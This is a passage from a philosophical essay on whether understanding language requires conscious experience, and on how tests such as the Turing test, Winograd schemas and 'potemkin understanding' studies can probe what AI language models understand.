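The Chinese room persuades many people because they imagine being inside it and feel sure that the symbols would mean nothing to them. Someone who reads Chinese would presumably notice something different. Some philosophers think this difference is an experience of meaning, as real as the taste of salt, and a few think that nobody understands anything without it. If those few are right, a computer without experiences understands nothing, however well it answers questions.

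### Two people listening to the news

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson described Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same French news broadcast. Both men hear the same sounds, but listening is a different experience for Jacques. Strawson holds that only Jacques has an "understanding-experience".

The experience of understanding that Strawson describes in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* is ordinary and occurs whenever people follow what they hear or read. He uses dull examples such as "This sentence is a sentence of English" because a sentence about a thousand bonobos on green bicycles would call up pictures and amusement, which he wants to set aside. He thinks that something remains when you subtract the pictures, the feelings and the sound of the words. He admits that it's hard to examine,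 because all you can usefully do is think the sentence again.

The broadcast is an imperfect example because Jack and Jacques don't quite hear the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* points out that a language sounds different to people who know it, partly because they attend to different features of the speech. An ambiguous sentence in your own language makes a better test. You can hear "I am going to the bank" as being about money or about a river, though the sounds are the same. If the two experiences differ, the difference is harder to explain by what you hear. But a sceptic can deny that they differ, or attribute the difference to mental images, such as a counter in one case and water in the other.

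### Knowing what you are thinking

Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, starts from people's knowledge of their own thoughts. If you are thinking that snow is cold, you can tell that this is a thought and not a pain, and that it is this thought and not one about Wednesday. You don't have to watch your own behaviour or work it out from evidence. His argument is roughly:

1. You can identify your conscious thoughts immediately, just by attending to them.
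2. You couldn't do this unless each kind of thought had its own kind of experience, which makes it the thought it is.
3. So each kind of conscious thought has its own kind of experience.

Hearing the words "snow is cold" in your head doesn't explain how you identify your thought, because a person can have the words without the thought. Pitt asks us to imagine a child of three, or someone who speaks only Hindi, replaying "muons and neutrinos are leptons" in her head. Adding that the rest of us know what our inner words mean doesn't solve the problem, because knowing that "snow is cold" means that snow is cold already involves a thought about snow, and we would have to explain how you identify that thought.

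Pitt also tries to produce the experience in his readers. Most people stumble over "The boat sailed down the river sank." He expects them to notice a difference when they reread the same words after learning that the sentence is about a boat that somebody sailed down the river. In *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content* (2011), he says that the experience of thinking differs from hearing and seeing as much as those differ from each other.

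The second premise is the doubtful one. Pitt supports it with the claim that only experienced qualities can be directly present in consciousness, which is close to what he wants to prove. The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017) similarly offers a choice between accepting an experience of thinking and denying that conscious thought exists.

We can avoid this choice because "conscious" has two uses, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers explains in a comment on Jesse Prinz's essay *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). A state may be conscious because there is something it is like to be in it, or because the person can use it in reasoning and report it. Your thought about snow could be conscious in the sense that you can report it, even if you experience only the inner sentence.

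### Images, inner speech and ease

Prinz thinks that all experience is sensory. He counts inner speech as imagined sound and emotions as bodily feelings. He agrees that understanding a sentence changes what it's like to hear it, but he explains the change by what understanding causes:

- If you learn that *ng'ombe* is Swahili for "cow", you will probably picture a cow.
- If you learn that *habari gani* is a question, you will repeat it with a rising pitch.
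- If someone asks "How are things going?", possible replies come to mind.
- If someone says "I'm very hot", you may feel annoyed by their vanity or worried about their temperature.

Prinz thinks the impression of grasping a meaning directly is an illusion. It arises because you can call up related words and images so easily that you mistake awareness of a word for awareness of what it means. The illusion disappears when you hear a foreign language or a sentence you can't parse.

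Vernazzani (2025), in *Language comprehension and the rhythm of perception*, says that most philosophers now accept that knowing a language changes the experience of hearing or reading it. He attributes the change to rhythm. A reader's eyes don't move steadily along the line, and knowing the language changes the pattern and speed of these movements. He thinks something similar happens when people listen to speech. Rhythm might also explain Pitt's sentence about the boat, if readers' eyes no longer get stuck at "sank" once they understand the sentence.

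In a reply to Prinz's essay, Strawson argued that life would be boring if we experienced only sensations and feelings. Children will sit motionless listening to a story, he noted, and the sounds aren't what holds their attention. Prinz answered that a thought can interest us even if we aren't conscious of its content, and that two interesting thoughts feel different because they lead to different images and further thoughts. He admitted that very abstract thoughts, such as those about a maths problem, are the hardest cases for his view.

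Strawson finds it obvious that we experience meaning, while Prinz finds the opposite obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people may simply differ in whether they have such experiences. Prinz's view is simpler, and he says nobody has found a clear case in which the meaning changes without any sensory change. But his view is very hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always suggest some image or bodily feeling that might have been there.

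Even if Strawson is right that the experience exists, his example doesn't show that Jacques needs it to understand. Jacques can also tell someone what the newsreader said. Suppose French began to sound to him just as it does to Jack, but he could still report and discuss every item. It would be odd to say that he no longer understood the news.

### "Now I can go on"

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar case in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person, A, writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another, B, watches. B suddenly says, "Now I can go on." B may have tried formulas and found that n² + n − 1 works, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series, or he may have had only a slight feeling of "That's easy!" before writing 41.

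B doesn't need any one of these experiences, since he can continue the series without it. None of them is enough, either. The formula could occur to B without his knowing how to use it, and he could feel certain and then write the wrong number. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding the series is not an experience that goes on while B looks at it. If B is justified in saying "Now I can go on" when a formula occurs to him, it is because of circumstances such as his having learned algebra and used such formulas before.

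Wittgenstein didn't simply make success the test of understanding in place of the experience. If B hesitates and can't continue, we might say he was wrong to think he understood. But if something interrupted him, we might say he had understood and then could no longer continue.

The claim that no experience is enough for understanding applies well to sentences. A well-known example from linguistics is "More people have been to Russia than I have." It sounds fine to most people, and they feel they understand it until they try to say what it means and find that it has no coherent meaning.

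Like rules, words also apply to an unlimited number of new cases. In Travis's story about the painted leaves, Pia and the botanist could both feel that they understood "green", but that feeling would not determine whether painted leaves count as green.

Strawson can accept this, because he doesn't think experience is enough either. In *Real Intentionality v.2*, he imagines Lucy, who is thinking about a moose called Mandy, and Louis, who has exactly the same experience because of a freak event in his brain. Louis has never had any contact with a moose. He isn't thinking about Mandy, because his experience has a different cause from Lucy's.

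It is harder to show that experience is unnecessary for understanding a sentence. A driver who keeps left at a sign saying "Keep left" while thinking about dinner seems to have understood it. But Strawson could say that she had a faint experience of its meaning and forgot it, or that she merely reacted to the sign without understanding it, and neither reply is easy to test.

Wittgenstein's argument also concerns an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them. Jacques still understands French in dreamless sleep, so understanding a language can't be an experience. But Strawson's claim is about what happens when Jacques takes in a particular sentence, which he isn't doing while asleep.

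Wittgenstein accepted that people sometimes experience meaning. Goldstein's *What does 'Experiencing Meaning' Mean?* gives several of Wittgenstein's examples. If you say "tree" ten times, the word seems to lose its meaning. If you take the title "Drawing Dogs" to be about dogs that draw, you may suddenly see that it could be about how to draw dogs. Wittgenstein called people who never have such experiences "meaning-blind", and compared this to lacking a musical ear. Goldstein says something is missing from their lives, but they could presumably still follow instructions and answer questions.

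### What the man in the room would notice

Searle's article was about understanding, not consciousness specifically, but his main evidence is what the man can tell about himself. The man would notice that he doesn't have the experience Jacques has when hearing French, and that he can't do what a reader of Chinese can. For instance, he can't say in English whether the customer ate the hamburger. If somebody passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the rule for those symbols and stay where he was.

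We can separate the experience from the ability by changing the thought experiment. Suppose a drug gives the man a strong feeling of understanding whenever he sees Chinese writing. He still doesn't know what happened to the hamburger, so he still doesn't understand. Now suppose instead that he learns to translate the stories, and runs outside when he gets the note about the fire, but the symbols never feel any different to him. Most people would probably say that he understands Chinese. If so, our main reason for thinking that the original man doesn't understand is what he can't do.

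But the man can report only on himself, and the Berkeley researchers' reply was about the whole system. If understanding requires experience, we would have to find out whether the system has experiences, and asking the man, who is only one part of it, wouldn't settle that.

### Three views of how consciousness is related to understanding

Some philosophers think that understanding consists in having a certain kind of experience. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* defends a view of this kind against the theory that grasping a thought consists in being able to draw inferences from it. People who hold such views often discuss the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has never seen colours. She knows from books that ripe tomatoes are red, but she seems to understand this better when she finally sees one. The example suggests that fully understanding some sentences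 requires certain experiences. But Mary lacked an experience of red, not an experience of understanding, and her story gives little reason to think that understanding "17 times 19 is 323" requires either.

On this view, a computer without consciousness doesn't understand any sentence. If we don't know whether a computer is conscious, we don't know whether it understands, even if all its answers are right.

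**Experience usually accompanies understanding.** Prinz's account fits this view, since he treats the images and feelings as effects of unconscious processing. Strawson objected that people would then register a sentence's content the same way machines do. Someone who accepts that consequence can judge a computer by what it does and how it does it, without first finding out whether it is conscious. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted it. In an email that Strawson quotes, Fodor wrote that a robot's thought that it's raining needn't differ from his own, because he didn't think his own thoughts were usually conscious.

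Strawson holds that only conscious beings can have thoughts about anything. This view is broader than his claim about understanding-experience, since he thinks that even a baby in the womb, which understands no sentences, can be aware of a sound.

Strawson's main argument concerns Luke, a robot without experience that collects purple pyramids and puts them in a box. One of Luke's internal states seems to be about the pyramid in front of it, but that state also carries information about the signals that reached its control system 50 milliseconds earlier, and about everything else that caused it. If carrying information is enough to make a state about something, then ripples in a pond are about whatever disturbed the water. Strawson denies that Luke's behaviour singles out the pyramid as what the state is about, because we could train a robot in a simulation until it had all the same states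 without ever meeting a pyramid.

Lucy's thoughts also have many causes, including light and activity in her nerves. Strawson says her thought is about Mandy because she takes it to be about Mandy, and that taking it this way is part of her experience. The only alternative he sees is Daniel Dennett's view that there are no facts about what thoughts are about, and that we talk as if there were because it helps us predict behaviour.

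But Luke's state may stay the same when Luke sees the pyramid from another side or in dimmer light, even though the signals change. That is a reason to think the state is about the pyramid rather than the signals. Strawson's own explanation also assumes what he set out to explain, because when Lucy takes her experience to be of Mandy, her thought is already directed at Mandy. He says that taking it this way is built into the experience, but also that Louis could have the same experience without thinking about Mandy. If an experience needs the right causes to be about a particular moose such as Mandy, he has to explain why an unconscious record with the same causes couldn't be about her too.

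Searle later defended the milder view that an unconscious state can be a thought if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, people can have beliefs while asleep, but a computer that could never be conscious has no thoughts.

Strawson holds that computers, like books and road signs, are about something only because of the people who make and use them. If he is right, a language model without consciousness can produce a true sentence about Waterloo, as a history book can contain one, but it has no thoughts about the battle. Finding an internal record like the Othello model's wouldn't change his mind, since he denies that a state's role in guiding behaviour can settle what it is about.

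## What test would show which kind of understanding a system has?

No test of behaviour could settle Strawson's argument with Prinz and Fodor. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test to avoid arguments of that kind. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if she can't, even after a long conversation about anything she likes, we should be prepared to say the machine thinks.

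The interrogator can ask about facts, emphasis or hints, so the game can cover all three aspects of an utterance. But it ends in a single verdict, which doesn't show which of them the machine has grasped. It also rewards pretence. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) points out that a machine can't answer "How tall are you?" without lying or dodging the question. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist may do little more than encourage a patient to go on.

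In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a certain kind of person, the interrogators chose it 73% of the time. Without that instruction they chose it 36% of the time, though the model presumably understood English equally well in both cases.

Ostapov's method leaves less room for evasion because an examiner grades each answer. LEIBNIZ can answer a simple question such as "Who lost at Waterloo?" just by finding a matching record in its database. A logical question such as "Did Napoleon win?" also requires a rule, in this case that whoever loses a battle doesn't win it.

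An examiner also needs to ask questions that the text doesn't answer. LEIBNIZ prints "No" to a yes-or-no question about an event if it finds no matching record. If it had been given only the sentence "Napoleon lost at Waterloo", it would print "No" when asked whether he fell ill there, although the sentence is consistent with either answer.

Both kinds of question test only the cognitive aspect, as Ostapov intended. The answers are the same for the guide's plain statement, his "It was Napoleon who lost at Waterloo" and the friend's warning.

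### The trophy and the suitcase

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of such pairs and named them Winograd schemas, after a similar example in Winograd's 1972 book.

The two sentences have the same grammar, and trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Levesque and colleagues expected "big" and "small" to appear in much the same contexts, so a program couldn't choose the answer by counting which words occur together. It would have to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small. They warned against pairs with a giveaway, such as one in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be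 carcinogenic, so a program could choose the answer without using the rest of the sentence.

The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58% and won no prize, according to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Within four years, the best score on the standard collection of 273 sentences was 90.1%. In *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) admit that the original proposal did not anticipate the subtle word patterns that neural networks would find. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's three inventors, co-wrote the review. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) attributes the progress to ever larger language models and more training on similar sentences.

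That extra training makes the scores hard to interpret. *WinoGrande* (2019) presented a much larger collection of schemas, filtered to remove giveaways. People got 94.0% right and the best model 79.1%. Models of the time trained on only 9,248 filtered examples did no better than guessing, and the researchers estimated that the best model would need over 118,000 to match people. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) reworded the original sentences in seven ways and found that the changes affected models and people differently.

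Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the successful systems had shown skill with pronouns in short passages, but not common sense. This may be true of the systems of 2020, but in 2012 the test's inventors had argued that only background knowledge could explain success. A model's score doesn't show whether it acquired that knowledge from text or found cues that nobody noticed.

### Predicting, acting, explaining and re-creating

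One remedy is to ask for more than one kind of performance. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, in *About Understanding* (2016), hold that an agent understands something to the extent that it has a complete and accurate model of its parts and how they are related. They propose four tests, each giving stronger evidence than the one before:

- **Prediction.** Someone who has noticed that the barometer falls before a storm can predict storms without knowing what causes them.
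- **Achieving goals.** This usually requires knowing causes, since holding the needle still won't keep the storm away. But people sometimes succeed by a trick that they don't understand.
- **Explanation.** The agent has to say how the parts affect each other.
- **Re-creation.** The agent has to produce a model detailed enough to reproduce the thing's essential features.

Thórisson and colleagues want an examiner to use all four, because any one of them could suggest understanding where there is none.

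The tests were meant for things in an agent's surroundings, but they also suit the friend's warning. A system could be asked to predict what the man will reply if he gets the point, find a way to make him prepare his bid properly, explain why the friend mentioned Napoleon, and invent a remark that would warn an overconfident chess player in the same way.

The ranking is doubtful for language models. They train on huge numbers of explanations, so explaining an idea well may be easier for them than using it even modestly well.

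### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then produced words that didn't rhyme where the scheme required a rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

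Their argument is about why exams work on people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly, so a few questions reveal the mistake. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, meaning the one that sorts all examples correctly, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S for which:

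if f is in F and f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then answer every question on an exam designed for people correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, so the exam may not be a valid test of a model.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models had failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

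*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students also memorise definitions they can't use. It also objects that doubling the error rates inflates them. The study doubled the error rate for recognising examples so that guessing would score 1, which means that models misjudged about 28% of the examples. The post also halves the other two rates, but according to the study those were never doubled, so the 40% figure shouldn't be halved.

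Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correctly classified examples to the keystone and found this helped only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A student who is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

They also had models produce an example or non-example of a concept and later judge whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in under 2%. The missing baseline matters less here, because a contradiction means at least one of the two answers is wrong.

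Results for newer models are mixed. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when a model judged its own example of a concept and 0.67 when it judged its own non-example. The mean of these two scores is 0.78, the same as in 2025, which suggests no progress. But GPT-4o, one of the worst performers in 2025, came close to the maximum on several of the 2026 tests, so scores evidently depend heavily on the choice of concepts and questions.

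A system can also be consistent without being right. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a set that physicians had confirmed. The pattern held across models but not across concepts within one model, so the evidence for it is only ten cases. Still, a model that consistently misapplies a concept would pass any test of consistency.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study using the game Minecraft, found that the gap in applying knowledge was "rapidly shrinking" in the strongest models. These models now had more trouble identifying what they needed to find out than applying what they knew.

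### Why a score can mislead

OpenAI's researchers found 132 Winograd schemas in the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 model that scored about 88% on such schemas. The score fell by less than three points when they left out the ones that might have leaked, so memorization explained little of GPT-3's performance. But an examiner usually can't inspect a model's training text to check for leaks.

Alternatively, a test can use invented subject matter. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language. In one of them, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as you stop pushing it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rules, state them precisely and make predictions. Together they passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed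 Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a more complicated one called Decay World. In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often the wrong amount, because they reverted to ordinary physics.

The form of a question can matter as much as its subject. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024) reports that reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions can change a model's performance. An examiner can test for cues in the wording by removing the context, as Pasternak did. A model that still does well must be using something other than the context.

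A low score may mean only that the model couldn't handle the question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested what models know about sentences both directly and by asking them questions about those sentences. For the languages with the most training data, the direct tests gave higher scores in 89.3% of the combinations of language and model size. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) found that models could often describe a new Chinese expression correctly but not restore the form it came from. Most often they gave a paraphrase instead. A model that paraphrases an expression correctly may know what it means and have misunderstood the task, so this failure may not be a potemkin even though it looks like one.

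Human scores need the same care. Without a human baseline, which the potemkin study lacks, we can't tell whether a model fails because of a weakness people don't share or because the question is hard for people too. Dropping every item on which people disagree, as *DRInQ* does, makes the human score too high.

### A test built on the Napoleon sentence

To find out which aspects of an utterance a system grasps, we can change one of them and see which answers change. Suppose the guide tells visitors, "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo." We ask three questions about this, and ask them again after each change. The right answers are:

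| Version | Does the speaker say that Napoleon lost? | Do the words better answer "What about Napoleon?" or "Who was it?" | Is the speaker informing people about the past or advising them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | What about Napoleon? | Informing |
| "won" replaces "lost" | No | What about Napoleon? | Informing |
| "It was Napoleon who lost the battle of Waterloo" | Yes | Who was it? | Informing |
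| The friend says the original words to the overconfident bidder | Yes | What about Napoleon? | Advising |

Each change should alter only one of the three answers. The last question has to be this coarse because "It was Napoleon who lost" suggests a correction, so a question that distinguished correcting from informing would mix the communicative and pragmatic aspects.

With two possible answers to each question, a system that guesses has one chance in 4,096 of getting all twelve right. But a system that answers each question correctly 95% of the time will get all twelve right only 54% of the time, so we should report both the share of single questions answered correctly and how often the system gets all twelve right.

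A model might recognize the warning in the bidder scene only because it has learned that friends of reckless businessmen give warnings. We therefore add a scene in which the same man is helping his daughter with her history homework and asks his friend what happened to Napoleon in 1815. The friend answers with the same words, but now they only inform him. We also change the bidder scene so that the friend says, "Napoleon won the battle of Austerlitz", which should turn the warning into encouragement.

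Next we vary what the hearer knows. Suppose the bidder believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and his friend doesn't know he believes this. When asked "What does the friend mean?", the system should still answer that the friend is warning the bidder. But its answer to "Will the bidder take it as a warning?" should change from "probably" to "probably not".

Then we vary what the reader believes exists. We tell the system what Claire believes about the clerk in Lyon and ask whether she thinks he has ever lost a battle. The answer should be yes for Claire and no for Paul, though both will say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If a third reader thinks Napoleon is a horse, the answer to "Could the loser have signed a letter the next day?" should change from yes to no for that reader. Zhang's results suggest adding a question that takes a further step, such as whether Claire thinks the clerk was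 once exiled to an island, because a system may accept her belief at first and then return to the usual one.

Waterloo appears in every model's training data, so we repeat the whole test with an invented general, Orsin. We tell the system that Orsin had never lost a battle until he attacked a larger army at Tolm without preparing. Finally, we ask it to write the bidder's reply and a similar warning for someone else, so that we can compare its statements about warnings with how it uses them.

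One set of sentences proves little, so a test would need a hundred or more sets built the same way, with people answering the same questions. The table lists some failures that would be informative if they recurred across many sets.

| Pattern of answers | What is probably missing |
|---|---|
| Reports that Napoleon lost when the guide says he won, but gets Orsin right | Putting the text before what it remembers |
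| Gets the facts right but gives both wordings the same question | The communicative aspect |
| Sees only information in every scene | The pragmatic aspect |
| Sees a warning even in the homework scene | Reasoning about the speaker's purpose, instead of relying on the setting |
| Expects the misinformed bidder to hear a warning | Keeping the hearer's knowledge apart from its own |
| Agrees that Claire's clerk lost a battle but denies that he was exiled | Reasoning within someone else's ontology |
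| Calls the remark a warning but writes "Yes, in 1815" as the bidder's reply to show that he got the point | Using what it can describe |

The strongest current models would probably do well on the first table, given the results on stress and implicature. The questions about Claire and the misinformed bidder look harder, but that is a guess.

None of these patterns is conclusive. A system that gives Paul's answer for Claire may have ignored the instruction to answer for her, just as the models in *CNeo-Bench* may have misread their task. Asking whether the friend is informing or advising also hints that he may be doing more than teaching history. The bidder would get no such hint in a real conversation, so his written reply is better evidence than the multiple-choice answer.

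Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the system produced its answers. Block's machine would pass if somebody had stored the right replies. Asking about invented generals makes that unlikely, but researchers would have to look inside the system to learn what it did instead. The score also wouldn't show whether the system could recognise a battlefield if it saw one, because the test is all text. And if two systems gave the same answers but only one had the experience that Strawson attributes to Jacques, the test wouldn't show which one had it.
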